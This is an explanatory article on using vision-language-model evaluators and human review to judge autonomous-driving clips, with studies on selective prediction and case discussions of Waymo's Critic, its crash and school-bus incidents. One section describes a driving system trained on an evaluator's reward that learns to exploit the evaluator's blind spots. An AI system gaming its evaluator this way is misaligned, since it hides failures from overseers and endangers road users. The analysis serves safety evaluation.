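Disagreement between evaluators is easier to interpret if the developer knows how much human drivers disagree. Cespedes and colleagues showed their 20 selected clips, half from Lima and half from New York, to ten student drivers from each city and to ten VLMs. The drivers and the VLMs answered the same 20 questions about each clip. Five of the answers were ratings from 1 to 10, for example of how hazardous the situation was.

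The average ratings of drivers from the two cities differed by only 0.13 standard deviations, while those of the Lima drivers and the VLMs differed by 0.75. On the ratings and on questions that required reasoning, such as who had the right of way, people agreed with one another more than they agreed with the VLMs.

People disagreed much more on hypothetical questions, such as what would have had to happen for the car to crash. On those questions, the VLMs disagreed with people no more than people disagreed with each other, so we could learn little about a VLM from a mismatch with one person's answer.

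The researchers also had a small Qwen model score how well pairs of written answers agreed. Average agreement between people and VLMs was 0.218 on a scale from −2 to 2, but fell to −0.004 without the two VLMs related to Qwen. Most of the measured agreement therefore came from models in the scorer's own family.

The study is small, and choosing clips on which VLMs disagreed probably made agreement lower than it would be on ordinary traffic. It has no reference answers, so it can't show whether the people or the VLMs judged the hazards better. It also didn't evaluate whether the recorded driving was acceptable.

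One clip from Lima shows that drivers can apply different standards to the same street. When asked whether it was safe for pedestrians to cross, one driver said yes because the cars were moving fairly slowly and the situation compared well with others in Peru. Another said no because there was no designated crossing and traffic was approaching. An evaluator could agree with either driver, so the developer would have to decide which standard the evaluator should apply.

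## Deciding which cases people review

A developer with far more clips than reviewers needs a rule for choosing what people watch. Waymo says its Critic lets engineers focus on the most complex cases, but its post doesn't explain how it picks them. Rarity, low confidence and disagreement are reasons to look at a clip again, but none of them measures how much harm a wrong verdict could do.

### Why severity needs its own trigger

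One way to combine doubt and harm is to multiply them:

expected harm = chance that the verdict is wrong × harm if it is wrong

Suppose an evaluator passes two clips. In the first, the car brakes a little roughly. The evaluator's confidence is 0.6, and the developer rates the harm of a wrong pass at 1. In the second, the car drives past a child at the kerb at a distance of 40 centimetres. The confidence is 0.99, and the harm is rated at 100. The expected harm is 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 for the first clip and 0.01 × 100 = 1 for the second, so people should watch the second clip first, even though the evaluator's confidence is much higher for it.

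Ranking clips by expected harm works only if the confidence is accurate. If the evaluator assigns a confidence of 0.999 to its verdict on the clip with the child, that clip's expected harm drops to 0.1 and people review the rough braking first. Evaluators are often overconfident, so it is safer to flag every clip in which someone could have been badly hurt, whatever the verdict or the confidence.

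The severity trigger should respond to what could have happened, since the car in this example hit nobody. A developer can calculate the potential severity from positions and speeds, but if the tracking software missed the child, the kerb would appear empty in that data. Rider complaints and jolts recorded by the car's motion sensors don't depend on the tracking software.

A simple review rule could flag a clip if any of these is true:

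| Trigger | Example of a threshold |
|---|---|
| Possible severity | A person within 1 metre of the car's path, or a time to collision under 1.5 seconds |
| Failing verdict | Both evaluators fail the clip |
| Disagreement | One evaluator passes the clip and the other fails it |
| Low confidence | Either evaluator's recalibrated confidence is below 0.8 |
| Rarity | The clip is among the rarest 2% |

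Averaging the signals into one score would be risky, because the clip with the child could look ordinary and have two confident passes, which would offset its severity. High severity should be enough by itself to send a clip to human review. For weaker signals, a developer can save time by requiring two together, such as slightly low confidence and moderate rarity.

### The four routes proposed after the Waymo test

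After testing three VLMs on 50 Waymo clips, vionwinnie proposed a routing table for sorting clips into scenario categories. "Uncertainty" here means the average entropy of the single runs.

| Route | Condition | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | Low uncertainty, and all three models agree | The developer accepts the category without human review |
| Ordinary review | High uncertainty, or the models disagree | The clip joins the regular queue |
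| Prompt check | The probabilities change a lot with the wording of the question | Someone examines the prompt, and a senior reviewer watches the clip |
| Possible new scenario | High uncertainty, no confident model, and probabilities spread almost evenly over the categories | Someone considers whether the clip needs a new category |

The test gave no evidence that the accept route works, because the three models did not agree on a correct answer for any clip. With one run per clip, Video-LLaVA's only answer was "Intersections", so the three models could agree only on that.

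Two of the other routes would probably receive almost no clips. Changing the prompt wording made little difference to any of the models, so few clips would need a prompt check. A clip takes the new-scenario route only when no model is confident, and Video-LLaVA was nearly always confident. Any clip that qualifies for this route also qualifies for ordinary review, so the software has to check the new-scenario condition first.

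The post recommends setting thresholds separately for each model, using only Cosmos's uncertainty to decide which clips need review, and using the other two models only to check agreement. It also recommends testing, on at least 500 clips, whether agreement among the three models predicts a correct answer.

The table has no condition for severity, rarity or how well the car drove. To use similar routes for driving verdicts, a developer would have to apply the severity trigger before accepting anything.

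### Accepting only the confident verdicts

Selective prediction means accepting an evaluator's verdict only when its confidence is above a threshold, and leaving the other cases to people or to another evaluator. To choose the threshold, the developer has people label a set of clips and counts the mistakes at each level. In this invented example, people have checked 1,000 verdicts:

| Minimum confidence | Share accepted | Wrong verdicts among those accepted | Error rate |
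|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 20% | 2 of 200 | 1% |
| 0.95 | 50% | 15 of 500 | 3% |
| 0.80 | 80% | 56 of 800 | 7% |
| None | 100% | 120 of 1,000 | 12% |

Plotting the error rate against the share of verdicts accepted gives a rising curve. A developer who tolerates a 3% error rate could accept half of the verdicts and have people judge the rest. If confidence were unrelated to accuracy, the curve would be flat at 12%, and a higher threshold would give people more verdicts to review without making the accepted ones more accurate.

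When bad driving is rare, an evaluator can have a low overall error rate by passing every clip, so the developer should plot a separate curve for the share of bad clips among the accepted passes.

A confidence threshold of 0.9 doesn't guarantee that 90% of the accepted verdicts are right. *SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) tested this threshold with four language models that chose the better of two chatbot answers. On the MT-Bench benchmark, 81% to 95% of the verdicts met the threshold, and 18% to 25% of those were wrong.

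### Thresholds that guarantee agreement with people

Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, describe a way to set the threshold so that accepted verdicts agree with the majority of human annotators at a chosen rate:

1. People label a set of cases, and the evaluator gives a verdict and a confidence for each.
2. Starting with a very high threshold, the developer calculates an upper limit on the disagreement rate among the accepted cases.
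3. The developer lowers the threshold step by step and stops before the limit exceeds the target.
4. For new cases below the threshold, a stronger model takes over, with a threshold of its own. If no model is confident enough, the case gets no automatic verdict.

The upper limit allows for chance in a small sample. If the evaluator disagrees with people on 12 of 200 accepted cases, the observed rate is 6%, but the upper limit at 95% confidence is about 9.5%, just low enough to meet a target of 10%.

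Jung and colleagues tested the method on pairs of text summaries, aiming for 90% agreement. They randomly split the data 1,000 times, each time using 500 labelled cases to set the thresholds. Accepting GPT-4's verdicts whenever its confidence was at least 0.9 covered 89.6% of the cases but met the target in only 42.0% of the trials. The full method accepted verdicts on 55.7% of the cases and met the target in 90.8% of the trials, slightly above the guaranteed 90% of trials. Two cheaper models produced more than half of the accepted verdicts.

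That leaves 44% of the cases without a verdict. Jung and colleagues found that the method tended to decline cases that people also considered subjective. One reviewer per case may therefore be too few for the cases that reach people.

The method in *SCOPE* has a simpler condition:

wrong verdicts among those accepted ≤ target rate × number accepted − 1

With a 10% target and 200 accepted verdicts, at most 19 can be wrong. This guarantee holds on average over many labelled sets, whereas the one in *Trust or Escalate* holds for any given set with a stated probability. On MT-Bench, the four models could accept 25% to 54% of verdicts at a 10% target, but at a 5% target the smallest could accept only 1.8% and the largest 7.2%.

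*SCOPE* also measures confidence by having the developer run each pair in both orders and average the probabilities the evaluator gives each option. This would suit an evaluator like the one in *DriveCritic*, which often changed its choice when researchers swapped the order of the two plans. If an evaluator gives whichever plan comes first a probability of 0.9, each plan averages 0.5, and the pair goes to a person.

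#### A second look before human review

More evidence can reduce the number of cases people have to judge. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026), a language model checks answers to factual questions. When it is unsure, it gets the top three results of a web search and checks the answer again, with a separate threshold for the second verdict. On one set of questions, searching raised the share that the model Qwen3-8B could accept from 5% to 74%, with a target error rate of 20%. With a 5% target, it could accept almost nothing even with the search results.

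The extra evidence made the models less sure in 14% to 29% of cases. The study labelled the remaining cases for human review but didn't carry out the review. For driving, a second look could add side-camera footage, lidar data or more frames per second.

#### Limits for driving

None of these studies tested evaluators of driving, and a developer would want far fewer errors than 5%. Under the condition in *SCOPE*, a target error rate of 0.1% requires at least 1,000 accepted verdicts on labelled clips with no mistakes. Like conformal intervals, these guarantees can fail in a new city or with new software.

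An evaluator can agree with people and still be wrong. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026), which offers similar guarantees, warns against treating them as certificates of correctness. If reviewers regularly overlook a type of bad driving, an evaluator can meet its target by overlooking it too.

### The cost of choosing among several rules

If a developer tries several confidence rules on the same labelled clips and reports the best one, that rule will usually look more accurate than it is. Suppose six rules each accept 100 clips, and each has a true error rate of 10%. If their results were independent, the best of the six would show an error rate of about 6% on average. Rules tested on the same clips overlap, which usually makes the effect smaller but doesn't remove it.

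*The Price of Choice in Selective Prediction* (Cieślak and Czyżewski, 2026) considers an auditor testing a company's claim that at least one rule on a list keeps errors below a target while accepting enough cases. To disprove the claim, the auditor has to show that every rule on the list fails, because if only one is shown to fail, the company can point to another.

They tested for the problem using the 1-to-5 scores that Kumar and colleagues had collected from three VLMs. A score more than one point from the human score counted as a serious error. Each of the six rules on the list, called confidence gates, used one of three measures of confidence (the probability of the top score, the entropy, or the gap between the two most likely scores) and aimed to accept either 65% or 90% of the scores. The claim was that at least one gate met the error target while accepting at least 60% of the scores.

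For each VLM, the researchers split the data ten times into one set for setting the gates and two for auditing them. Every one of the 60 audits had a range of error targets that no gate met, but where the claim that some gate did was hard to refute. Within that range, the data looked exactly like a mixture of imaginary datasets, in each of which one of the gates met the target. The range was typically about 5 to 6 percentage points wide. In 28 of the 30 splits, the middle of the range from one audit set also fell within the range from the other.

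The labels matter here too. The researchers repeated the test for one VLM on a dataset with at least three annotators per item, where the VLM was also much more accurate. The range shrank to 0.33 points, and the middle of the range carried over in only three of ten cases.

These results don't show that confidence gates are useless, and the data had nothing to do with driving. They show that a claim about a list of rules needs more checking than a claim about one. For rules that combine up to K separate ranges of confidence, the number of labels grows roughly in proportion to

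K × (1 − a) / (a × g²)

where a is the minimum share accepted and g is the amount by which the rules miss the error target. Halving g therefore quadruples the number of labels. A developer can avoid much of this cost by choosing one rule in advance and testing only that rule on new clips.

### Asking the evaluator whether it has seen enough

An evaluator could also decline to give a verdict when the video doesn't show enough. General-purpose VLMs aren't yet good at this. *Benchmarking Evidence Sufficiency in Vision–Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Nguyen, Chowdhury and Das, 2026) tested them on 2,830 questions about nuScenes scenes, each in two versions. One version included the images needed to answer, while the other left out something essential, such as the earlier frames that show whether a car is moving, so the right response was to abstain.

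The five VLMs still answered 30% to 71% of the questions when the evidence was missing, and declined to answer 7% to 17% when they had all the evidence they needed. Qwen3-VL-8B answered 83% of the questions about motion correctly with the full evidence, but it both answered correctly with the evidence and abstained without it on only 1%. An evaluator with this weakness could judge a car's speed from frames that don't show it, and the clip would not reach a reviewer.

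Training on pairs of this kind cut Qwen's rate of unsupported answers from 51% to under 2%. However, the test questions had the same kinds of missing evidence as the training questions, so the gain might be smaller for kinds the training didn't cover.

### One week of review

In a hypothetical week, a fleet produces 100,000 clips, and 1,000 of them show bad driving. The review rule flags 8,000 clips, including 700 of the bad ones. At three minutes per clip, reviewing them takes 400 hours, or a week's work for ten people.

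A random selection of 8,000 clips would contain only about 80 bad ones, so the rule makes review nearly nine times as productive. Even so, more than 90% of the flagged clips show acceptable driving. This table counts each clip once, under the first trigger that applies:

| Trigger | Clips flagged | Bad driving | Review time per bad clip found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible severity | 1,000 | 150 | 20 minutes |
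| Failing verdict | 500 | 300 | 5 minutes |
| Disagreement | 2,000 | 150 | 40 minutes |
| Low confidence | 3,500 | 80 | 2.2 hours |
| Rarity | 1,000 | 20 | 2.5 hours |

Reviewing low-confidence clips takes 175 of the 400 hours and finds 80 bad ones, so the developer might lower that threshold and use the time elsewhere. The rarity trigger finds the fewest bad clips, but the clips it selects may also reveal scenarios missing from the tests. The severity trigger could be worth keeping even if it found fewer bad clips than the others, because the failures it finds matter more.

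### Auditing what the rule leaves out

The 92,000 unflagged clips contain 300 missed failures, a rate of 0.33%. The developer doesn't know this rate and has to estimate it by having people watch a random audit sample. A sample of 1,000 clips takes 50 hours to watch and would contain about three missed failures.

An estimate based on three finds is very rough. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.06% to 0.87%, or roughly 60 to 800 missed failures in the week. There is also a 4% chance that the sample contains none.

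Finding nothing doesn't prove that the rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of finding no failures in n clips is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still plausible:

upper limit with 95% confidence ≈ 3 / n

This shortcut is often called the rule of three. If an audit of 1,000 clips finds no failures, the rate is probably below 0.3%, which still allows about 276 missed failures among 92,000 clips. To show that the rate is below 0.01%, people have to watch about 30,000 clips without finding a failure, which takes 1,500 hours.

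Even a good system could fail such an audit. If the true rate were 0.005%, half the limit, a sample of 30,000 clips would have a 78% chance of containing at least one failure. If the audit found one, the developer would need to audit about 47,000 clips in total to show the same limit.

Spreading the audit over 30 weeks would make the work manageable, but the result would mix software versions, evaluators and road conditions. If any of these changed halfway through, the earlier clips would be of little use for estimating the current rate.

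Auditing more heavily where failures seem likely can improve the estimate. Suppose 12,000 of the unflagged clips nearly set off a trigger and contain 200 of the 300 missed failures. Auditing 500 of these and 500 of the other 80,000 would yield about nine failures instead of three. The developer has to scale up the count from each group separately, as with Zoox's clusters. But the typical error in the estimated total falls only from about 166 to 144, because most of the uncertainty comes from the 80,000 clips that look safest.

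### Failures that set off no trigger

In some ordinary-looking clips, the evaluators all miss a failure and are confident in their scores. Changing the review thresholds won't catch these failures without flagging almost every clip, and adding another evaluator helps only if it makes different mistakes. The developer therefore has to rely on random audits or outside reports.

Outside reports played a large part in exposing that Waymo's cars were illegally passing stopped school buses. The US road-safety regulator NHTSA opened an investigation after a news report that a Waymo car had driven around a stopped school bus in Atlanta in September 2025. NHTSA's opening document, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, lists no other report of the problem. Texas officials then counted at least 19 illegal passes since the start of the school year, according to The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis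 illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026). In December, Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles to update their software.

None of this shows whether Waymo's Critic had flagged the incidents. But an evaluator could plausibly miss one. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes another pass, in Austin in January 2026. It was daylight, the road was dry and nobody crashed. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, so an evaluator that compared the car with the surrounding traffic would not have marked the pass as unusual.

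The bus had cameras that record vehicles passing its extended stop arms. Most bad driving isn't recorded this way, so a lack of complaints is weak evidence that a car drives well.

When a failure is reported, the developer can search its logs for every similar clip and have people watch them all, whatever their scores. This shows how often the evaluators miss that kind of failure. If they miss it often, the developer can add a permanent rule for human review, such as flagging every clip with a stopped school bus.

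### When the reviewers are wrong

People also make mistakes. In the Austin incident, the Waymo car correctly stopped for the bus and was the first vehicle to do so. It then sent a query to a remote assistance agent about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The agent answered "No", which led the car to commit a violation by driving past while the stop arms were still out. However, the agent was answering a live request and couldn't study the scene for as long as a clip reviewer can.

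Even a small reviewer error rate can distort an audit. If reviewers wrongly fail 0.5% of good clips, an audit of 1,000 clips would produce about five false failures along with the three real ones. The developer would then estimate more than 700 missed failures instead of 300. Having a second person check each reported failure takes little time because there are so few.

Failures that reviewers overlook are harder to correct. If reviewers catch 90% of bad driving, the weekly review finds 630 of the 700 bad clips in the queue, and the limit after a clean audit rises from 3/n to about 3.3/n. The developer can measure the reviewers' catch rate by mixing clips of known failures into the queue.

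#### Deference to a displayed score

A reviewer who sees "pass, 97%" beside a clip may be less likely to fail it. Psychologists call this automation bias. It would be especially damaging in an audit, where the evaluators have confidently passed most of the clips, because reviewers might approve the mistakes that the audit is meant to find.

No one seems to have published a measurement of how often people who review driving clips defer to an AI score. In the Austin incident, the car asked a question without suggesting an answer, so it isn't an example of such deference. Semantic-Drive's annotation form was already filled in with the AI judge's answer, which could have encouraged deference, but Guillen-Perez didn't compare it with a blank form.

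A developer can measure how seeing the evaluator's score affects reviewers by taking clips on which the evaluator is known to be wrong and showing the score to a random half of the reviewers. If 85% of those without the score catch the mistake but only 65% of those with it do, showing the score has lowered the detection rate by 20 percentage points. The test should also include clips on which the evaluator is right, since a score or a written reason might help reviewers notice a brief event.

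Until it has such results, the developer should have reviewers give a verdict before they see the evaluator's. They can then read the evaluator's reasons and change their minds, and the software should store both verdicts. Mixing audit clips into the ordinary queue also helps, because people who know that nearly every clip has already passed may watch less carefully.

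## Using evaluator results to release software

A developer can use an evaluator's scores to compare a new version of its software with the old one on the same clips. The scores alone can't show that the new version is safe enough to carry passengers, so a release decision needs other kinds of evidence as well, each with its own weakness:

| Evidence | What it adds | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
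| Evaluator scores | A fast comparison of two versions on thousands of clips | The evaluator may miss whole kinds of bad driving |
| Simulator validation | A check that the simulated car and traffic behave like real ones | It covers only the conditions that someone compared |
| Closed-course tests | The real vehicle's braking and steering in front of staged hazards | A test track allows few scenarios |
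| Crash and injury rates | Harm that actually happened | Most of the data arrives after release |
| Expert review | A judgement on whether the evidence fits together | Experts may overlook something nobody measured |

Crash rates are the most direct evidence of safety, but they take a long time to collect. At Waymo's rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, a new version would have about seven in its first 10 million miles. A version with a 50% higher rate would have about ten, but one with an unchanged rate would still have a 14% chance of ten or more. The rates are less certain where a company has driven less. Waymo had driven 92.1 million driverless miles in Phoenix by the end of June 2026 but 8.6 million in Atlanta, where the same rate would produce about six injury crashes.

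Experts often review the evidence in the form of a safety case, a structured argument that links each safety claim to its support. Because safety cases can run to hundreds of pages, *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar et al., 2025) tested whether four language models could review them. The models found some real problems, but they also hallucinated and made comments too general to be useful. The researchers concluded that people were still needed. All four models, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1, are now old.

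### One evaluator as both reward and test

Waymo says its Critic supplies rewards when the Driver trains in simulation, flags poor driving on the road and verifies fixes. Using one evaluator for all three purposes is risky because training removes the failures the evaluator detects and may leave those it misses.

Suppose a driving system fails in 200 of 10,000 simulated clips, and the evaluator catches 150 of them. The developer then trains the system with the evaluator's scores as the reward, which removes 90% of the failures the evaluator can detect.

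| | Before training | After, same blind spots | After, blind spots exploited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures the evaluator catches | 150 | 15 | 15 |
| Failures it misses | 50 | 50 | 80 |
| All failures | 200 | 65 | 95 |
| Evaluator's recall | 75% | 23% | 16% |

The evaluator's failure count falls by 90% in both outcomes, but the real number of failures falls by about 68% in the first and 53% in the second. The evaluator's recall also drops sharply, even though nobody changed the evaluator, because most of the remaining failures are ones it can't detect.

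The last column shows what happens if training also creates new failures. Suppose the evaluator can't distinguish a 50-centimetre gap beside a parked van from a 1-metre gap, and the reward favours smooth progress. Passing closer to the van means a smaller detour and a slightly higher reward, so training will gradually move the car closer to the van. This can happen without the system having any information about the evaluator's weakness, because training reinforces whatever scored well.

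Fixing failures found on the road has a similar weakness. If the Critic misses a failure, it can't send that failure for correction. Even when it flags one, it may approve a proposed fix that contains a kind of error it overlooks.

Apparently no one has published a measurement of how far any driving system has learned its evaluator's errors. The safety researcher Philip Koopman raised a related concern about developing robotaxis with synthetic data, asking Axios, "You have AI talking to AI. Where's the ground truth?" The numbers in the table are invented, so they show how the problem could arise but not how large it is at Waymo or anywhere else.

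### Keeping the test separate from training

One safeguard is a held-out evaluator, which the developer never uses as a reward. To avoid sharing the training evaluator's errors, it should have a different base model and, if possible, different inputs. If the training evaluator's scores keep rising while the held-out evaluator's scores stay flat, the system is probably learning to exploit the training evaluator's errors rather than to drive better.

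A held-out evaluator becomes less useful each time the developer uses it to choose between versions, because the best result is partly luck. If the scores of 20 equally good versions have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the highest score will be about 0.9 points above the average. The developer should score the chosen version again on new clips, and ideally reserve one evaluator for the final check.

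The developer also needs fresh human labels on clips of the new version's driving. In the worst case in the table, a random sample of 1,000 clips would contain nine or ten failures. At its original recall of 75%, the evaluator would catch about seven, but at 16% it would catch one or two. This sample is too small to measure recall precisely, but it would probably reveal such a large drop.

Finally, the developer should repeat the checks whenever the driving system or the evaluator changes. If both change at once, the results can be very misleading. In this invented example, the developer runs both versions of the software through both versions of the evaluator, using the same scenarios:

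| Share of clips failed | Old evaluator | New evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Old software | 2.0% | 1.4% |
| New software | 2.1% | 1.5% |

The new software fails slightly more often than the old under either evaluator. But the new evaluator is more lenient, so a developer who compared only the old software under the old evaluator with the new software under the new evaluator would see failures fall from 2.0% to 1.5%. People would still have to label the clips on which the evaluators disagree to find out whether the leniency is justified.

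### Waymo's separate safety framework

Waymo responds to this concern by saying that the Critic doesn't determine which software is deployed. The company says it deploys a new Driver only after confirming the "absence of unreasonable risk" through its safety framework. In its August 2026 post, Waymo says it bases readiness decisions on several complementary evaluation methods, expert human judgement and safety governance. It also mentions validation on closed courses.

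This arrangement makes sense if the other methods can catch what the Critic misses. Waymo doesn't say in either post how it weighs conflicting results or how often the framework has stopped a release that the Critic had approved. Those details would show how much the framework adds.

Waymo has published more about its collision avoidance testing. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes how the company compares its driving system with a model of an attentive human driver in the same conflicts. The model is called NIEON, for a non-impaired driver with eyes on the conflict. Waymo counts collisions and, separately, those that would cause injuries.

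NIEON, the modelled human driver, responds faster to more sudden conflicts. Waymo sets the pass mark by choosing how quick this driver is, much like choosing a percentile of the human population. A slower driver makes the test easier, so "better than the human model" means little unless the developer also discloses this setting.

### The Reference Driver

The Reference Driver is Waymo's newer model of a human driver. NIEON mainly predicts when a person would respond, while the Reference Driver also chooses whether to brake, swerve or do both, and can change its plan as events develop. *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. Three of the paper's seven researchers are at Delft University of Technology and four are at Waymo.

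The model is based on active inference, a theory from neuroscience in which people act to avoid surprising or unwanted observations. At each moment, it goes through these steps:

1. It estimates the other vehicle's position and speed from how large the vehicle appears and how fast that size is growing. It can't detect growth below a certain threshold.
2. It predicts many possible paths for the other vehicle, favouring those that obey traffic norms. If the vehicle breaks a norm, the model relaxes this assumption.
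3. It measures how badly its current plan fits its preferences, such as avoiding a collision, staying in lane, keeping its speed and not braking harshly. It adds this "surprise" to a running total.
4. If the total is below a threshold, it continues with its plan. Otherwise, it compares a limited number of new plans and picks the best one it finds.

In one simulated run, the model follows another car at 15 metres per second with a gap of 1.5 seconds. The car in front brakes hard. The model takes 0.6 seconds to detect this, another 0.6 seconds to accumulate enough surprise and 0.2 seconds to move its foot to the brake pedal, so its total response time is 1.4 seconds.

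#### How the researchers tested it

Schumann and colleagues compared the model with human data in three kinds of conflict. They adjusted its settings by hand to fit the first two, then used the same settings for the third.

In the first, the car ahead braked suddenly. Across 896 simulated runs, the model responded later when the gap was longer and braked harder in more urgent situations, as people do in published studies.

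In the second scenario, an oncoming car crossed into the driver's lane. The human data came from 21 or 22 people driving each of three versions in a simulator in Leeds. When the oncoming car headed directly for them, most people crashed, and the model crashed in 82% of its runs. Letting the model evaluate ten times as many plans reduced its crash rate to 52%. When the other car only partly entered the lane, the model typically steered at least half a second later than people did.

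The third was the strongest test because the researchers hadn't tuned the model for it. In it, a car turned right on a red light into the path of a driver who had a green light. The model's median response times were generally within 0.2 seconds of human drivers' times in a Canadian simulator study. Like the human drivers, the model avoided most crashes when the other car had first stopped at the line, but often crashed when the other car hadn't stopped.

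These results are good evidence that the model behaves like the people in the studies, but weaker evidence that it represents a "careful and competent" driver, as Waymo says it does. A driving system could crash in most of the head-on cases and still match the model. When the researchers removed the gradual build-up of surprise, the model reacted faster and avoided every crash in the harder version of the junction test, so making the model more human can also make it easier for a driving system to outperform.

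The tests also covered only conflicts with one other vehicle, which didn't react to the driver. Schumann and colleagues say the model needs further work to represent how people notice movement across their view, such as a pedestrian stepping into the street.

#### How it differs from a VLM's opinion

The Reference Driver drives through the same conflict as the car being tested. The developer then compares the two outcomes, such as whether each car crashed and at what speed, instead of getting a verdict as with a VLM evaluator. Researchers can check the Reference Driver's response times against those of real people and trace a late response to a particular step.

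Its scope is much narrower than a VLM's. It can't judge whether a car should have driven past a police officer's signal or a stopped school bus. Like a rule-based metric, it depends on accurate positions and speeds for other road users.

Waymo (2026) says the Reference Driver can also model proactive avoidance, which means anticipating a risk before a conflict begins. The three published tests measure responses after another vehicle has done something unexpected. An earlier model by some of the same researchers dealt with blocked views in ordinary driving, but that doesn't test whether the current model slows down as much as a careful person would.

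Waymo has released research code under a non-commercial licence, so outside researchers can run some of these checks themselves.

### The Santa Monica collision

On January 23, 2026, a Waymo car with no one inside struck a nine-year-old child near a primary school in Santa Monica, California. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the child got out of a car in a queue and crossed quickly in front of it, from behind a stopped SUV. The Waymo car, travelling at 17 miles per hour, braked but hit the child, who fell, then walked to the kerb and reported minor injuries.

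Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) reports that the car slowed to under 6 miles per hour before contact and that, according to the company's peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14. A car at 14 miles per hour has more than five times the kinetic energy of the same car at 6.

Waymo didn't name the model, and it made the comparison several months before it announced the Reference Driver. None of the three tests of the Reference Driver involved a pedestrian, so they don't support the 14-mile-per-hour figure either.

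The comparison also leaves out how fast a careful person would have been driving in the first place. Koopman told Axios (*Robot vs. human*, 2026) that a careful, competent driver would have adjusted to the chaos of school drop-off or taken another route, and so avoided a panic stop. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) lists other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby, and the agency is investigating whether the car was appropriately cautious in these conditions.

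If the car had been going 15 miles per hour instead of 17, it might have stopped just short of the child. At constant deceleration, slowing from 17 to 6 miles per hour takes the same distance as stopping from about 16. The speed limit at the crash site was 25 miles per hour, but a 15-mile-per-hour school zone had ended about 40 feet earlier. The speeds are approximate, and a slower car would have reached the child's path at a different moment, so this rough calculation isn't a reconstruction of the crash.

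If a developer starts the modelled human at the same speed as the automated car, the test measures only the emergency response. To test caution, the developer has to start both drivers earlier, before the child is visible, and let each choose its speed.

### The school-bus recall

A test of collision avoidance wouldn't have revealed Waymo's illegal passes of stopped school buses, because no collision had occurred in the Austin cases by January 2026.

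Waymo finished updating the software on the affected cars on November 17, 2025, and filed a recall in December. When it announced the recall, it said it believed the recent fixes were sufficient and declined to suspend service in school districts, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). By late January, Waymo had at least two dozen school bus violations in Austin, at least four of them since the update, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*.

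In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked. Most of the reported incidents NHTSA had identified came after the update. Waymo told Reuters that it had significantly improved how its cars behave around school buses and had received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*.

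Neither count measures how well the fix worked. The period after the update was much longer than the part of the school year before it, and the fleet was growing, so incidents could rise even if each encounter became safer. The absence of citations is also limited evidence, partly because schools close for the summer. It would be better to compare illegal passes per encounter with a stopped bus before and after the update. Waymo told CBS News that its cars safely handle thousands of school-bus encounters a week, so it probably has the data to calculate this.

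The January pass in Austin came eight weeks after the update and followed a wrong answer from a remote assistance agent. Testing the driving software alone, or with a simulated agent who always answers correctly, would have missed this failure. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

No public source shows whether Waymo's Critic helped to verify the update. But the case shows that a developer can believe a fix is sufficient and its vehicles can still commit the same kind of violation on the road. After releasing a fix, a developer should have people review every new instance of the kind of encounter the fix was meant to handle, until there are enough to estimate the failure rate.

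### What regulators require

The US has no federal performance standard for autonomous vehicles, and none for how accurate an AI evaluator must be. NHTSA does require companies to report certain crashes, and Waymo filed such a report five days after the Santa Monica collision. That requirement doesn't cover a vehicle that illegally passes a school bus without crashing.

The UN regulation on automated lane keeping allows manufacturers to use simulation as evidence, particularly for situations that are hard to create on a test track. They must show that the simulator is valid for those situations and that its results match physical tests. The regulation also includes simple models of a competent human driver to help decide which collisions a system should be able to prevent. It sets no accuracy requirement for a learned model that scores the results.

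The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 aims for self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. It leaves the detailed safety principles to the government and doesn't specify how a developer should validate an AI evaluator.
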